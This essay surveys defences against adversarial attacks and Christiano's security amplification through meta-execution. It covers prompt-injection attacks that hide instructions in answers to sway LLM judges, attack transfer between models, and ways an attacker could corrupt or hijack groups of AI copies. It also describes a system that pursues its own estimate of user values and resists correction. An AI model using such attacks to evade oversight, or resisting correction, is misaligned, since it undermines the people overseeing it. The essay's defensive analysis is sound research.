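Feature squeezing seems to do best, but most of its benefit on digits came from one component. Reducing the colours alone raised the change needed to fool the model to 3.86, and combining the methods raised it only another 23%, to 4.76. That is about 17% of the brightness range per pixel, which a person might well notice. On CIFAR-10, the change needed was 0.601, or only about 1% of the range per pixel.

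These figures are the smallest changes the researchers found, and smaller ones may exist. For colour reduction alone on CIFAR-10, they reported a change of 0.945, more than they later needed against the combined defence. A picture that beats the combination should almost always beat colour reduction too, so the earlier search probably missed smaller changes.

Adversarial examples transferred between the three detectors, which helps explain why combining them added so little. Examples built to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

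### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

Testing a group of models against a fixed set of attacks gives an upper limit on its accuracy against someone who can choose the attack. A picture is safe only if no attack works on it, and a test can't try every attack. Suppose a group withstands a standard attack on 700 out of 1,000 pictures, but an attack adapted to the group fools it on 600 of those. The group's measured accuracy drops from 70% to 10%, although the group hasn't changed.

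The limit can be very loose because some defences only make attacks harder to search for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference worked by hiding the signals that standard attacks follow, and that other researchers got around all seven.

Even a defender who tries to think like an attacker can miss an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues beat thirteen published defences, although their designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated.

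That warning applies to the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which examines each picture at several resolutions and was about 40% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. Combining the answers from different layers inside the network raised this to about 50%, and combining three such networks raised it to about 70%. These results came from a standard automated set of attacks, so 70% is an upper limit on its robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that the defence also adds random noise before and after it enlarges each low-resolution copy. Noise can make an attack harder to find without removing the weakness it exploits, which is another reason to distrust a score from standard attacks.

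*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds that more than ten years of work has not produced a defence that is robust in practice, has guarantees and scales to large models.

### The case for more diverse groups

The groups that He and colleagues beat may have been too small or too similar. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes training many weak defences, each on a differently transformed version of the same pictures, and combining their answers, for example by majority vote. It found that the best transformation depends on the attack, so two or three can't cover every attack, but a large and varied collection might. This argument is good if the attacker has to choose one standard attack, but weaker if the attacker can search for a change that fools most of the collection at once.

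Systems from different developers can share weaknesses even when they are very good at their task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go. The exploiting program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, with less than 14% of the training computation KataGo used. The exploit also worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

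The same post gives a reason to mix models in Christiano's plan. A model that questions copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail, but it may also be good at finding such questions because it shares their weaknesses. A hostile copy would presumably know less about a different model's weaknesses, at least those it doesn't share.

The most encouraging result for language models concerns judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. An attacker can hide instructions in an answer to make the judge give the wrong verdict. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, but 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models that voted.

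Maloyan points out that Condorcet's theorem can't explain this improvement, because Gemma under attack was right less than half the time. He attributes it to the variety of the models. But he also found that attacks transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time. If each of the other six judges had independently fallen for 62.6% of the attacks that fooled Gemma, a majority of the committee would have been fooled about 63% of the time. The real figure was less than a third of that, so most of the other judges must have been considerably harder to fool.

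Maloyan found proprietary models less vulnerable than open ones, so some of the improvement could come from adding stronger judges to a weak one. Comparing the committee with its best member would separate this effect from the effect of combining judges. An attacker who knows the committee could also look for instructions that work on at least four of the seven judges, and the 19.3% is reassuring only if the tested attacks were designed to do this.

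### How much extra effort a group costs

For pictures, we can estimate the most that diversity could add. Suppose a change of size 1 is enough to fool any one member, and a change that fools one member has no effect on the others. The separate changes then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so fooling *m* members takes a change of size √*m*. Fooling three members out of five takes a change 1.7 times as large as fooling one, and fooling 51 out of 101 takes one 7.1 times as large. Doubling the size of the change an attacker needs requires four times as many members.

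Real groups do worse than this because their weaknesses overlap. To defeat the specialist defence, He and colleagues had to fool eleven classifiers at once. By this estimate, if the classifiers' weaknesses had been unrelated, fooling all eleven would have required a change about 3.3 times as large as fooling one. The actual change was 1.8 times as large. Even this figure may overstate the defence's benefit, because the attack on the group had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the attack on the single classifier could produce any wrong digit.

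The size of a change matters less for text, since an attack on a language model doesn't have to be invisible if no person reads it. Christiano's measure of security, the work needed to find an attack, is more relevant for text, and it depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose an attacker has to fool all three models in a group, one phrase in a hundred fools any given model, and the models' weaknesses are unrelated. An attacker who tries phrases at random and learns only whether the whole group was fooled needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can test each model separately needs only about 300 tries on average to find a phrase for each, and can then combine the phrases if they don't interfere with each other.

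Security amplification requires each added model to multiply the difficulty of an attack, as happens when the attacker can't test the models separately. An attacker who can test them separately faces only a fixed amount of extra work for each added model. Keeping the models secret would help, but Papernot and colleagues' attacks on commercial services worked without access to the models' internals. If the group includes models anyone can download, the attacker can practise on those. A diverse group therefore probably makes a well-informed attacker's work only a few times harder, and less if its models share weaknesses.

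## How can a system that fails on particular inputs be corrected?

Even with more voters, whether copies or different models, an attacker still has inputs that fool most of them. Three older methods can reduce such failures without independent voters. Boosting trains each new voter on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Self-correction runs a faulty program on random inputs in place of the one the user cares about. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a single classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of one input. Each method has a theorem that depends on a condition that is hard to meet in open-ended language tasks.

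### Training on earlier mistakes

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is almost always right. Such a weak learner studies labelled examples and produces a rule that sorts inputs into two categories, with an error rate of, say, 40%. Running it repeatedly and taking a vote may achieve nothing. A deterministic learner produces the same rule every time it gets the same examples, as Conroy (2008) notes in *COS 511*, a set of notes on a lecture by Robert Schapire.

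Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, solved the problem by changing the examples:

1. Train a first rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train a second rule on a mixture in which the first rule gets half of the examples right and half wrong.
3. Train a third rule only on examples about which the first two disagree.
4. Take the majority of the three.

The first rule does no better than chance on the mixture in step 2, so a second rule that beats chance there must contain information that the first lacks.

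Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each rule errs on 20% of its own training mixture. The first rule errs on 200 inputs, which make up half of the second rule's mixture, and the other 800 make up the other half. If the second rule errs on 20% of each half, it gets 40 of the 200 and 160 of the 800 wrong. Both rules are then wrong on 40 inputs, and they disagree on 320. The third rule decides those 320 and gets 64 wrong, so the majority vote is wrong on 104 inputs, or 10.4%.

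In general, if each rule has an error rate of at most β on its own mixture, the majority vote's error rate is at most 3β² − 2β³. This is also the formula for three independent votes, but Schapire's proof doesn't assume independence. For example, suppose the second rule errs only on inputs that the first rule also got wrong. The two rules then share 80 mistakes and disagree on 120 inputs. The third rule gets 24 of those 120 wrong, so the majority vote again makes 104 mistakes.

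The designer can treat the three rules as a single rule and repeat the procedure. Six levels, using up to 729 rules, reduce an error rate of 40% to about 0.24%.

### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced a simpler method called AdaBoost. It builds one long sequence of rules, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance how far the learner will beat chance. Every training example has a weight, and the weights start out equal. Each round has three steps:

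1. The learner trains on the weighted examples and produces a rule. Let ε be the share of the total weight on examples that the rule gets wrong.
2. The rule receives a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate rules count for more.
3. The program multiplies the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α and the weight of each one it got right by e^(−α). It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

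When ε is 40%, α is about 0.2, so the misclassified examples gain 22% in weight and the others lose 18%. The misclassified examples then make up exactly half of the total weight, as in Schapire's second step. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules.

Suppose each rule's weighted error is at most ½ − γ. After *T* rounds, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most

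exp(−2γ²T).

*The training error theorem for boosting*, a teaching note from Princeton, limits the final vote's errors by tracking the total weight of the examples without rescaling it. Each round multiplies this total by at most exp(−2γ²). If the final vote gets an example wrong, the increases in that example's weight must have at least offset the decreases, so it still has at least its starting weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. The shrinking total therefore limits how many examples the final vote can get wrong.

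If γ is 0.1, each rule may be wrong on up to 40% of the weight. With a thousand examples, 346 rounds bring the bound on the final vote's error rate below one in a thousand, so the vote makes no mistakes on them. The bound on the error of a majority of independent votes, each right with probability ½ + γ, has the same form, with the number of votes in place of *T*.

### What the weak learner has to manage

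These results require the learner to beat chance on every possible weighting of the examples. This is a strong requirement because one weighting puts all the weight on a single example, so the learner must be able to get any one example right when no other example counts.

Conroy's notes give an example in which the learner beats chance only on the original mixture. A quarter of the time, the input is one fixed item. Otherwise it is a random string of *n* bits, and the strings' correct labels follow no pattern. The learner soon gets the fixed item right but can only guess on nearly all of the strings, so its error rate is about 3/8. That is better than chance, but no reweighting can lower it much, because the learner can't infer the label of a string it hasn't seen.

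Boosting's premise holds exactly when some weighted vote of the available rules already gets every training example right by a clear margin. Boosting is a way to find such a vote if one exists. If every rule the learner can produce gets an input wrong, boosting can't correct the failure.

The designer has to find the failures before training on them. Schapire's method gets half of the second rule's training examples by drawing ordinary examples until the first rule gets one wrong. If the first rule fails once in a million, each such example takes about a million draws. The method will therefore never add an attack to the training data if it is too rare to turn up by chance.

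### When the labels are wrong

AdaBoost keeps adding weight to an example that its rules misclassify. If the example's label is wrong, AdaBoost increasingly trains later rules to fit that mistake.

Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that randomly flipped labels can defeat a broad family of boosting methods that includes AdaBoost. For any method in this family and any rate of flipped labels above zero, they construct a set of examples that the method would learn perfectly from correct labels. With labels flipped at that rate, the method gets half of the set wrong, even if training is stopped early.

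The set has four examples, two of them identical, and the right answer to all four is yes. Two rules vote on each example with varying confidence. The first gives a confident yes to one easy example and a weak yes to the other three, so it would get all four right on its own. But when noise sometimes flips the easy example's label, a confident yes incurs a large penalty. The method therefore gives more weight to the second rule, which is confidently right about one of the other three examples but weakly wrong about the identical pair, and the final vote gets that pair wrong.

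Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reply that the failure comes from combining the rules as a weighted sum, not from the algorithm or its measure of error. Long and Servedio had themselves pointed to boosting methods that combine rules in a branching structure and tolerate random noise. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which another alternative, BrownBoost, also coped with noise better than AdaBoost. So this particular failure seems avoidable.

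Long and Servedio cite a proof that if a share η of the labels is flipped at random, no booster that treats its learner as a black box can guarantee accuracy above 1 − η. An overseer who mislabels 1% of examples would therefore limit the guarantee to 99%. This matters for Christiano's plan, which is meant to make failures far rarer than 1 in 100.

### Disguising the input

Even an excellent boosted classifier usually makes some mistakes, and an adversary can choose an input that triggers one. For certain mathematical functions, however, self-correction makes a faulty program almost certain to be right on every input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised this method, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their results.

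The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program *P* is meant to compute *f* but always fails on up to one eighth of its inputs. To find f(x), pick a random number *r*, run the program on x + r and on *r*, and subtract:

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both outputs are right, the result is *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), which equals *f*(*x*). The inputs come from a finite range in which addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so *x* + *r* is as random as *r*. Each call therefore has at most a 1/8 chance of landing on a bad input. The chance that either call does is at most 1/4, so the result is right with probability at least 3/4 for every *x*. The corrector repeats this with a fresh *r* each time and takes the most common answer. By Warmbrand's formula, 249 repetitions reduce the chance of error to one in a billion.

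For example, a program meant to multiply numbers from 0 to 99 by three, wrapping around at 100, might always fail on twelve inputs, including 42. An adversary who knows this submits 42. The corrector picks a random number *r*, say 71, and runs the program on 42 + *r*, which wraps around to 13, and on *r* itself. The program returns 39 and 13. Their difference is 26, which is correct because 3 × 42 = 126 wraps around to 26. At most 24 of the 100 possible values of *r* lead to a bad input, and the adversary can't influence the choice.

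If the flawed agent discussed earlier, which always failed on the same 1% of inputs, were computing a linear function, the disguise would make its failures random instead of tied to particular inputs. An adversary would then have a 2% chance of causing a failure per attempt, and a majority vote would nearly eliminate that chance.

A user who doesn't know the right answers can still check that the program is good enough to correct. One test draws two random inputs and checks that the outputs for each, added together, match the output for their sum. A program that always returned zero would pass this test, so a second test checks that raising the input by one changes the output by the right amount. For the function that gives the remainder after division, Warmbrand's version of these tests almost always passes a program that is wrong on fewer than one input in 432 and almost always fails one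 that is wrong on more than one in eight. A program with an error rate between those two may pass or fail.

Other functions need more calls. If *f*(*x*) can be computed from the values of *f* at *c* points, each individually random, then the method works for a program that is wrong on at most 1/(4*c*) of inputs. Computer scientists call such functions random self-reducible. Multiplying two numbers takes four calls because the corrector has to split both numbers, so the program may be wrong on at most one input in sixteen. Matrix and polynomial multiplication are also random self-reducible.

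The argument also assumes that the program answers each call independently. A hostile agent that saw both calls could coordinate its answers, much as Alice and Bob did when they played two games at once. A designer could prevent this by sending each call to a fresh copy of the program with no memory of the other call.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against small changes to its input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a picture and ask a classifier for the category. They repeat this with fresh noise and return the most common answer.

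If the classifier gives the top category with probability at least p_A and any other category with probability at most p_B, then the vote provably stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Size is again the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the formula for correlated votes. With two categories, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the top category wins 99% of the noisy copies, *R* is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of size 1 could alter a hundred pixels by 25 each on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

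To prove this for two categories, they look for the worst classifier that would still be right on 99% of the noisy copies. It turns out to have a flat decision boundary, at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size *d* then lowers its success rate from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With the numbers above, a change of size 0.5 lowers the rate from 99% to 91%, a change of size 1 lowers it to 63%, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. Every other classifier does at least as well. A picture changed by less than 1.16 may still fool the classifier without noise, but it can't fool it on more than half of the noisy copies, so it can't flip the vote.

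The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. But the classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total size of about 194, while the guaranteed radius is 1.16. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. A picture counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier gets it right and provably still does after any change up to the stated size.

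| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the designer has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. The sample size limits the radius that can be certified, even when the classifier is perfect. If the classifier gives the same answer on all of 1,000 copies, the designer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Getting the same answer on all of 100,000 copies increases the certified radius to only 1.9.

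### Certification in 2025 and 2026

The main complaint about randomized smoothing is still how much sampling it requires. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art in certifying robustness because it scales to large networks, but reports that it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is one attempt to make certification faster.

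*LipNeXt* (2026) also criticizes smoothing methods for relying on chance. They typically issue a false certificate less than 0.1% of the time, which the paper describes as too often for security-critical uses. *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly a network's output can change as the input changes. This gives a guarantee without sampling, and the paper applies it to networks with a billion parameters.

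Smoothing has also reached systems built on language models, at least for sorting inputs into fixed categories. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to measurements of network traffic. Its system withstood attacks more often than the certificates promised in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. A fixed attack overstates robustness and a certificate understates it, so the true figure probably lies somewhere in that gap. The attacks were also fairly weak, since the researchers built them against a different model. (The two figures aren't fully comparable either, because the measured one leaves out inputs that the system misclassified before any attack.)

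### What open-ended language tasks lack

Boosting needs a label for every example and voting needs answers that match, but essays and plans offer neither. A designer could boost the checkers instead, since a checker only has to approve or reject a proposal. But the labels would come from people or models judging the same proposals, so a proposal persuasive enough to fool them would be mislabeled in the training data. Unlike random noise, these errors would all favor approving bad proposals that are persuasive.

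Adversarial training uses a similar idea without the theorem. The designer searches for attacks during training and adds them to the training set. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues called it the most successful defence that lacks a proof, but designers can test the result only against attacks they know.

Self-correction faces a deeper obstacle, because its guarantee for every input requires that a single disguised input reveal nothing about the original. A program that multiplies by three can work under that condition, but a lawyer can't give useful advice about a contract without learning that the question concerns a contract. A designer could add random rewording to meta-execution as a weaker disguise that keeps the meaning. This may break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but a persuasive argument will probably still work.

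Smoothing also works with noise other than a bell curve and inputs other than pictures. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general version, which requires a choice of noise and a measure of how far apart the noisy versions of two inputs are. For text, the noise could hide most of the words. Suppose a filter judges a 100-word message by reading ten words at random, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces any five words, about 42% of the samples will contain at least one replacement. A filter that was right on 95% of samples from the original message will still be right on at least 53%, so the majority vote will still be correct. With six replacements, that minimum falls below half, so a correct vote is no longer guaranteed.

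Few tasks allow a reader to ignore nine words in ten. Small changes should also sometimes change the answer. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, but a system certified against one-word changes would have to treat both versions alike. A certificate also guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong. In the attacks that concern Christiano, the adversary may write the whole message, so there may be no similar honest message whose answer the system could give instead.

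## How does meta-execution keep any one copy from seeing the whole input?

Meta-execution, Christiano's proposal for security amplification, lets a group of copies respond to a message that none of them has read in full. The copies decide together in small steps, and at each step one of them works out what should happen next. Another approach, adding noise to the message, won't help much if an attacker wrote all of it.

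### Messages, pointers and four operations

Meta-execution represents all information as messages, which contain text and pointers. A pointer refers to another message or to a copy of the agent, but a copy sees the pointer only as a label, such as [red]. Because messages can point to other messages, a tree of short messages can represent something as long as a book.

The process starts with the message "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The pointer [red] leads to everything the system remembers, and [blue] leads to what it has just received. The first copy sees the sentence and the two labels, but not what they lead to. It can then do four things:

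- follow a pointer and read the message there
- create a new copy of the agent and get a pointer to it
- send a message to a copy and read its reply
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own work.

A copy can mention things it has never looked at, for example by asking another copy "Is [green] larger than [purple]?" The recipient sees the same two labels and can look at what they stand for or ask other copies for help.

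The first copy replies with what the system should do and what it should remember. An ordinary program then carries out the action and stores the new memory.

A copy sees only a few messages at a time, but these operations don't stop it from following one pointer after another until it has read everything. The input therefore stays divided only if the copies are willing to delegate.

### Fixed messages, budgets and yes-or-no answers

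No copy can alter a message. If a copy asks another to sort the list [purple], it gets back a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays unchanged. When a copy answers a question, the system likewise keeps the original copy and adds a second version that remembers the exchange. The asker can continue the conversation with the second version or start again with the first.

Christiano chose this rule because it is hard to say when a copy should change something that others are using. Programmers rely on conventions about which parts of a program may change which data, but these differ between programs, so the agent would have to know the right ones from the start. If nothing can change, a copy only has to give an accurate and helpful reply. The rule probably improves security too, since a hostile copy can mislead those who question it but can't tamper with what others have stored.

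To limit the total work, the program gives the first copy a budget of, say, a billion operations. Reading or sending a message uses one operation. A copy that asks a question also passes on part of its budget, and the recipient can return what it doesn't use. For example, a copy with 1,000 operations left might use one to ask a question and pass on 400. If the recipient uses 150 and returns 250, the copy that asked has 849 left. A copy that runs out has to reply immediately, though its reply can be a request for more operations.

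The program that carries out the final action can't understand English, so it reads the answer by asking the copies simple questions. If the system should print "OK", the program asks for the first character and then for that character's numerical code, which is 79 for a capital O. The code is itself a message, so the program asks whether the number is zero and whether it is odd, then repeats both questions for half the number, rounded down. Identifying 79 takes fifteen yes-or-no questions. If a reply is anything but yes or no, the program asks again.

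### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose a user has told an assistant to switch off the lamp over the card table unless Ann is playing solitaire, and the message "Ann is not playing solitaire" arrives. Christiano sketched how copies could parse such a sentence, and we can extend his sketch into a complete example:

1. The first copy has a pointer to "the string with list of characters [c]". It asks a new copy to divide the string into words.
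2. The new copy has helpers look at one character each and say only whether it is a space. They find four spaces, so the copy can reply with "the sentence with list of words [x]" without knowing any of the words.
3. Five more copies read one word each. From then on, each copy represents its word and answers questions about it. One of them knows that its word is "solitaire", the name of a card game, but not what the sentence says about the game.
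4. Another copy asks these five about the grammar of their words and builds a representation of the meaning. At the top is "the assertion that [p] satisfies property [q]". The pointer [q] leads to "does not satisfy the property [r]", and [r] leads to "is currently performing action [s]".
5. The first copy asks whether this assertion rules out the exception in the user's instruction, which the system has stored in the same form. Helpers compare the two piece by piece with questions such as "Are [p] and [m] the same person?" They report that the person and the action match and that the assertion denies what the exception requires.
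6. The instruction is to do [a] unless the exception applies, so the first copy replies "do [a]". The program reads out [a] with simple questions and switches off the lamp.

The group has acted on the sentence although no copy has read more than one word of it.

Most sentences are harder to divide. A copy that reads only the word "bank" can't tell whether it means a river bank or a place to keep money, so it has to ask about the neighbouring words, and each answer reveals a little more of the sentence. Some abilities may be lost entirely when a task is divided. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of translation, which Christiano credits to Wei Dai. A person may translate well without being able to explain how, and so can't break the task into steps for others. Christiano would divide it anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might know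 no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

### What the attacker has to overcome

A few copies read the attacker's exact words, but each of them sees only a small piece. All the others read text that copies have written. The attacker influences this text, because it is about the input, but the copies also influence it, and they try not to write anything that could corrupt its reader. Christiano's hope is that an attacker will have to do extra work to overcome this second influence. (He later tried to make this precise with a measure of how complex an attack must be.)

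Meta-execution also adds what Christiano calls a level of indirection, because the copies start by asking what an agent should do with an input instead of starting with the user's question. A reader, Donovan, asked whether this indirection mainly provides security, while the rest of meta-execution mainly provides capability. The indirection does protect the first copy, which would otherwise read the user's question directly. But pointers and delegation protect the copies further down and also let the group handle large problems, so they provide both security and capability.

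The protection must work even if nobody discovers the vulnerability. With enough capability amplification, a group might learn which inputs corrupt its members and avoid them. Christiano doesn't count this as security amplification, because it wouldn't help a weak agent in a reasonable amount of time. It would also fail against an adversary smarter than the group, who could find weaknesses the group had missed.

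He considered three imaginary vulnerabilities to see whether any would be an obstruction, a kind of vulnerability that a round of security amplification doesn't make much harder to exploit. He described his reasoning as informal and didn't claim to show that meta-execution could deal with any of the three.

### A phrase that corrupts its reader

In the first case, a copy fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of it. Revealing the phrase one letter at a time wouldn't help, because a copy that had seen "not playing so" might guess the rest. In the lamp example, no copy needed to see the phrase, because the copies exchanged pointers to its parts. But in a longer task the copies write many sentences of their own, and an attacker can try to steer them into writing the phrase.

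Christiano suggests that copies treat the input with suspicion and choose their words partly at random. Suppose a thought can be expressed in a thousand ways, one of which contains the phrase, and each copy picks one at random. An attacker who gets a copy to express the thought once has a 0.1% chance of producing the phrase. If copies express it a thousand times during the task, the chance that the phrase appears at least once rises to 63%.

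Reliability amplification can help at this point, because each appearance of the phrase is now a matter of chance. If three copies do every step, and each reads its own random wording, two or more will see the phrase at the same step only about three times in a million. Over a thousand steps, the chance of this is about 0.3%. (This assumes that the two good copies always outvote a single corrupted one.)

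The method works only if the phrase that triggers the failure is unusual. If a copy failed whenever it read the words "one more", random wording would often produce them, and Christiano would consider such an agent too insecure to start with. Random wording also doesn't help if the thought itself causes the failure, since a copy would then fail on all thousand versions. If a single word is enough to cause the failure, any copy that has to read that word will fail.

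The work of examining every word this carefully can be spread over several rounds of amplification and distillation. In one round, the group might divide sentences into words. After distillation, a later group can divide a thousand-word message into fifty sentences and give each copy of the new model a whole sentence, without repeating all the word-by-word work.

### An argument that is convincing but wrong

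Random wording wouldn't protect a group that has to judge arguments from a greater intelligence. Some of these arguments might persuade a copy whether or not their conclusions were true, and in the extreme case such an argument might exist for any conclusion. Dividing the text into words only postpones the problem, because the group eventually has to decide whether the argument is sound.

Christiano suggests dividing up the evaluation as well. A copy would receive a question such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and decide how to investigate it without reading all three parts. This is easy for some arguments. If every [F] is a [G], and [x] is an [F], then [x] is a [G], whatever the labels stand for. It is harder to evaluate the argument that a bridge is safe because similar bridges have lasted fifty years, since somebody has to decide how similar they are. Christiano believed people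 could find at least slightly abstract methods they would trust more than their immediate intuition, but he considered this mainly a question for experiment.

He also needed a reason to think that abstract evaluation would be more secure. He considers someone wrongly persuaded by an argument if, after fully understanding how it persuaded them, they would not think it should have. The group can apply this test by reviewing a record of its own reasoning. If a bad argument still seems convincing after the review, either a single step contains a persuasive trick, in which case the group can divide that step further, or the reviewers are wrong about whether this sequence of steps should convince anyone.

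The second explanation could lead to an obstruction. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the group, and the group's record might also convince its reviewers, and so on at every level of review. Further rounds wouldn't make this argument any harder to find. For example, suppose the easiest attack on a single copy takes 100 hours to find, each round doubles that time, and an argument that survives every review takes 10,000 hours to find. After seven rounds, the first attack would take 12,800 hours, so the attacker would look for the argument instead, and more rounds wouldn't improve security.

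Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he doubted that "unreasonable" is the right word for an argument that remains convincing under such careful scrutiny. But a simple mistake in reasoning might survive every review if all the copies make it. Suppose they all believe that if most [A] are [B] and most [B] are [C], then most [A] are [C]. Most jockeys are men, and most men weigh more than 60 kilograms, but most jockeys don't. A copy that read the whole argument might notice that the conclusion is absurd. Abstraction would hide that clue from a copy that saw only the labels, and a reviewer with the same belief would approve its reasoning.

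### An intuition that nobody can break down

Division has to stop somewhere, because people can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say anything about how they did it. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but a few could be very unreliable. Christiano's example is a person who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the most important step in a decision depend on such an intuition.

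Even if the group can't look inside the intuition, it can change how it uses it:

- It can ask about many versions of the case with the details varied at random, in case one particular wording causes the trouble.
- It can examine the case abstractly for reasons to distrust an intuition about it.
- It can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the rest.
- It can compare the answers to a range of similar cases.

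A person who panics at two versions out of twenty is probably reacting to the details of those two. If the person panics at all twenty, varying the details doesn't help, because a vote over the answers will still return the panicked answer. Christiano replies that if the intuition survives all these checks, it isn't clear why we should call it a vulnerability, though he doesn't say that we can be comfortable with it.

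An intuition can survive every variation and still be mistaken, just as two lines of equal length can look unequal however often we redraw them. We know that the impression about the lines is wrong because we can measure them. The group can correct a mistaken intuition if it has some independent way to check, but for many moral questions there may be none.

### Why the same method serves capability and security

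Capability, broadly defined, includes coping with hostile inputs, so capability amplification includes security amplification. Dividing a large question helps with both, because weak copies can answer it together and each copy reads less of the attacker's text. Christiano still treated them as two problems because one might be solvable without the other and a narrower claim is easier to test.

Giving each copy a smaller piece to read doesn't help against random failures, since those failures don't depend on the input. Voting protects against them by giving several copies the same job, instead of the different jobs that copies get in meta-execution.

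### Harm that no copy can see

Christiano was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the system aligned. He later concluded that it couldn't work on its own. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that many small, not very bright agents could together produce a powerful understanding unless they were in effect running an advanced AI program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he aims to combine agents that don't do these kinds of optimisation without introducing them.

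Steps that look harmless on their own can add up to a harmful process. *Universality and security amplification* describes a group that first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour would be best by those values. Neither question looks dangerous, but a system that acts on the second answer is pursuing its own estimate of the user's values, and it may resist correction if that estimate is wrong. The user is then no longer in control, even though every copy has cooperated. Christiano thinks the copies could avoid this only if they understood which kinds of optimisation cause such trouble, and he expects that understanding to require theoretical progress.

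An attacker could also exploit the group without corrupting any of its members. In Christiano's contest for objections, a commenter pointed out that meta-execution is Turing-complete, so it can run any computer program given enough time and memory. One pointer could lead to the program's data and another to its current position. An input might then get the group to run a program the attacker chose, while each copy sees only a trivial step, such as replacing one symbol with another.

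A group that refused to follow instructions in its input would be safer, but this is hard to guarantee in a system meant to answer general questions. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that can run arbitrary programs although nobody designed it to, warns that attackers can use this accidental ability against the rest of a system. The commenter mentioned a known technique in which an attacker who can't add code to a program takes control by running pieces of its existing code in a new order.

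William Saunders added that designers might have to accept that the group can run arbitrary programs, and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, limiting what each copy sees has a drawback, because copies that each see one symbol probably won't notice a hidden program that a copy reading the whole input might.

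## Does splitting a query into simple parts make the group harder to attack?

Dividing an attack into pieces protects the group only if the pieces are safer to read than the whole. Christiano's proposal for meta-execution relied on examples to make this plausible. He later gave a more general argument, which assigns every query a complexity and tries to show that splitting a query always yields simpler ones. (A query here is anything one can ask an agent over a text channel, including a long exchange of messages.)

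The argument has three premises:

1. Above some base complexity k₀, the group can split every query into pieces that are simpler than the query.
2. Every query up to the base complexity is safe, so the simplest attack on a single copy has a complexity k_A that is greater than k₀.
3. If every member of a group behaves corrigibly, so does the group.

By the first premise, the group splits a query of complexity k_A into pieces simpler than k_A, and no query that simple can corrupt a copy. All the members therefore stay corrigible, and by the third premise the group does too, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than k_A. The designer can then build a group whose members are groups, and the argument applies again. Christiano hopes that enough rounds will leave no attack at any complexity an attacker could reach.

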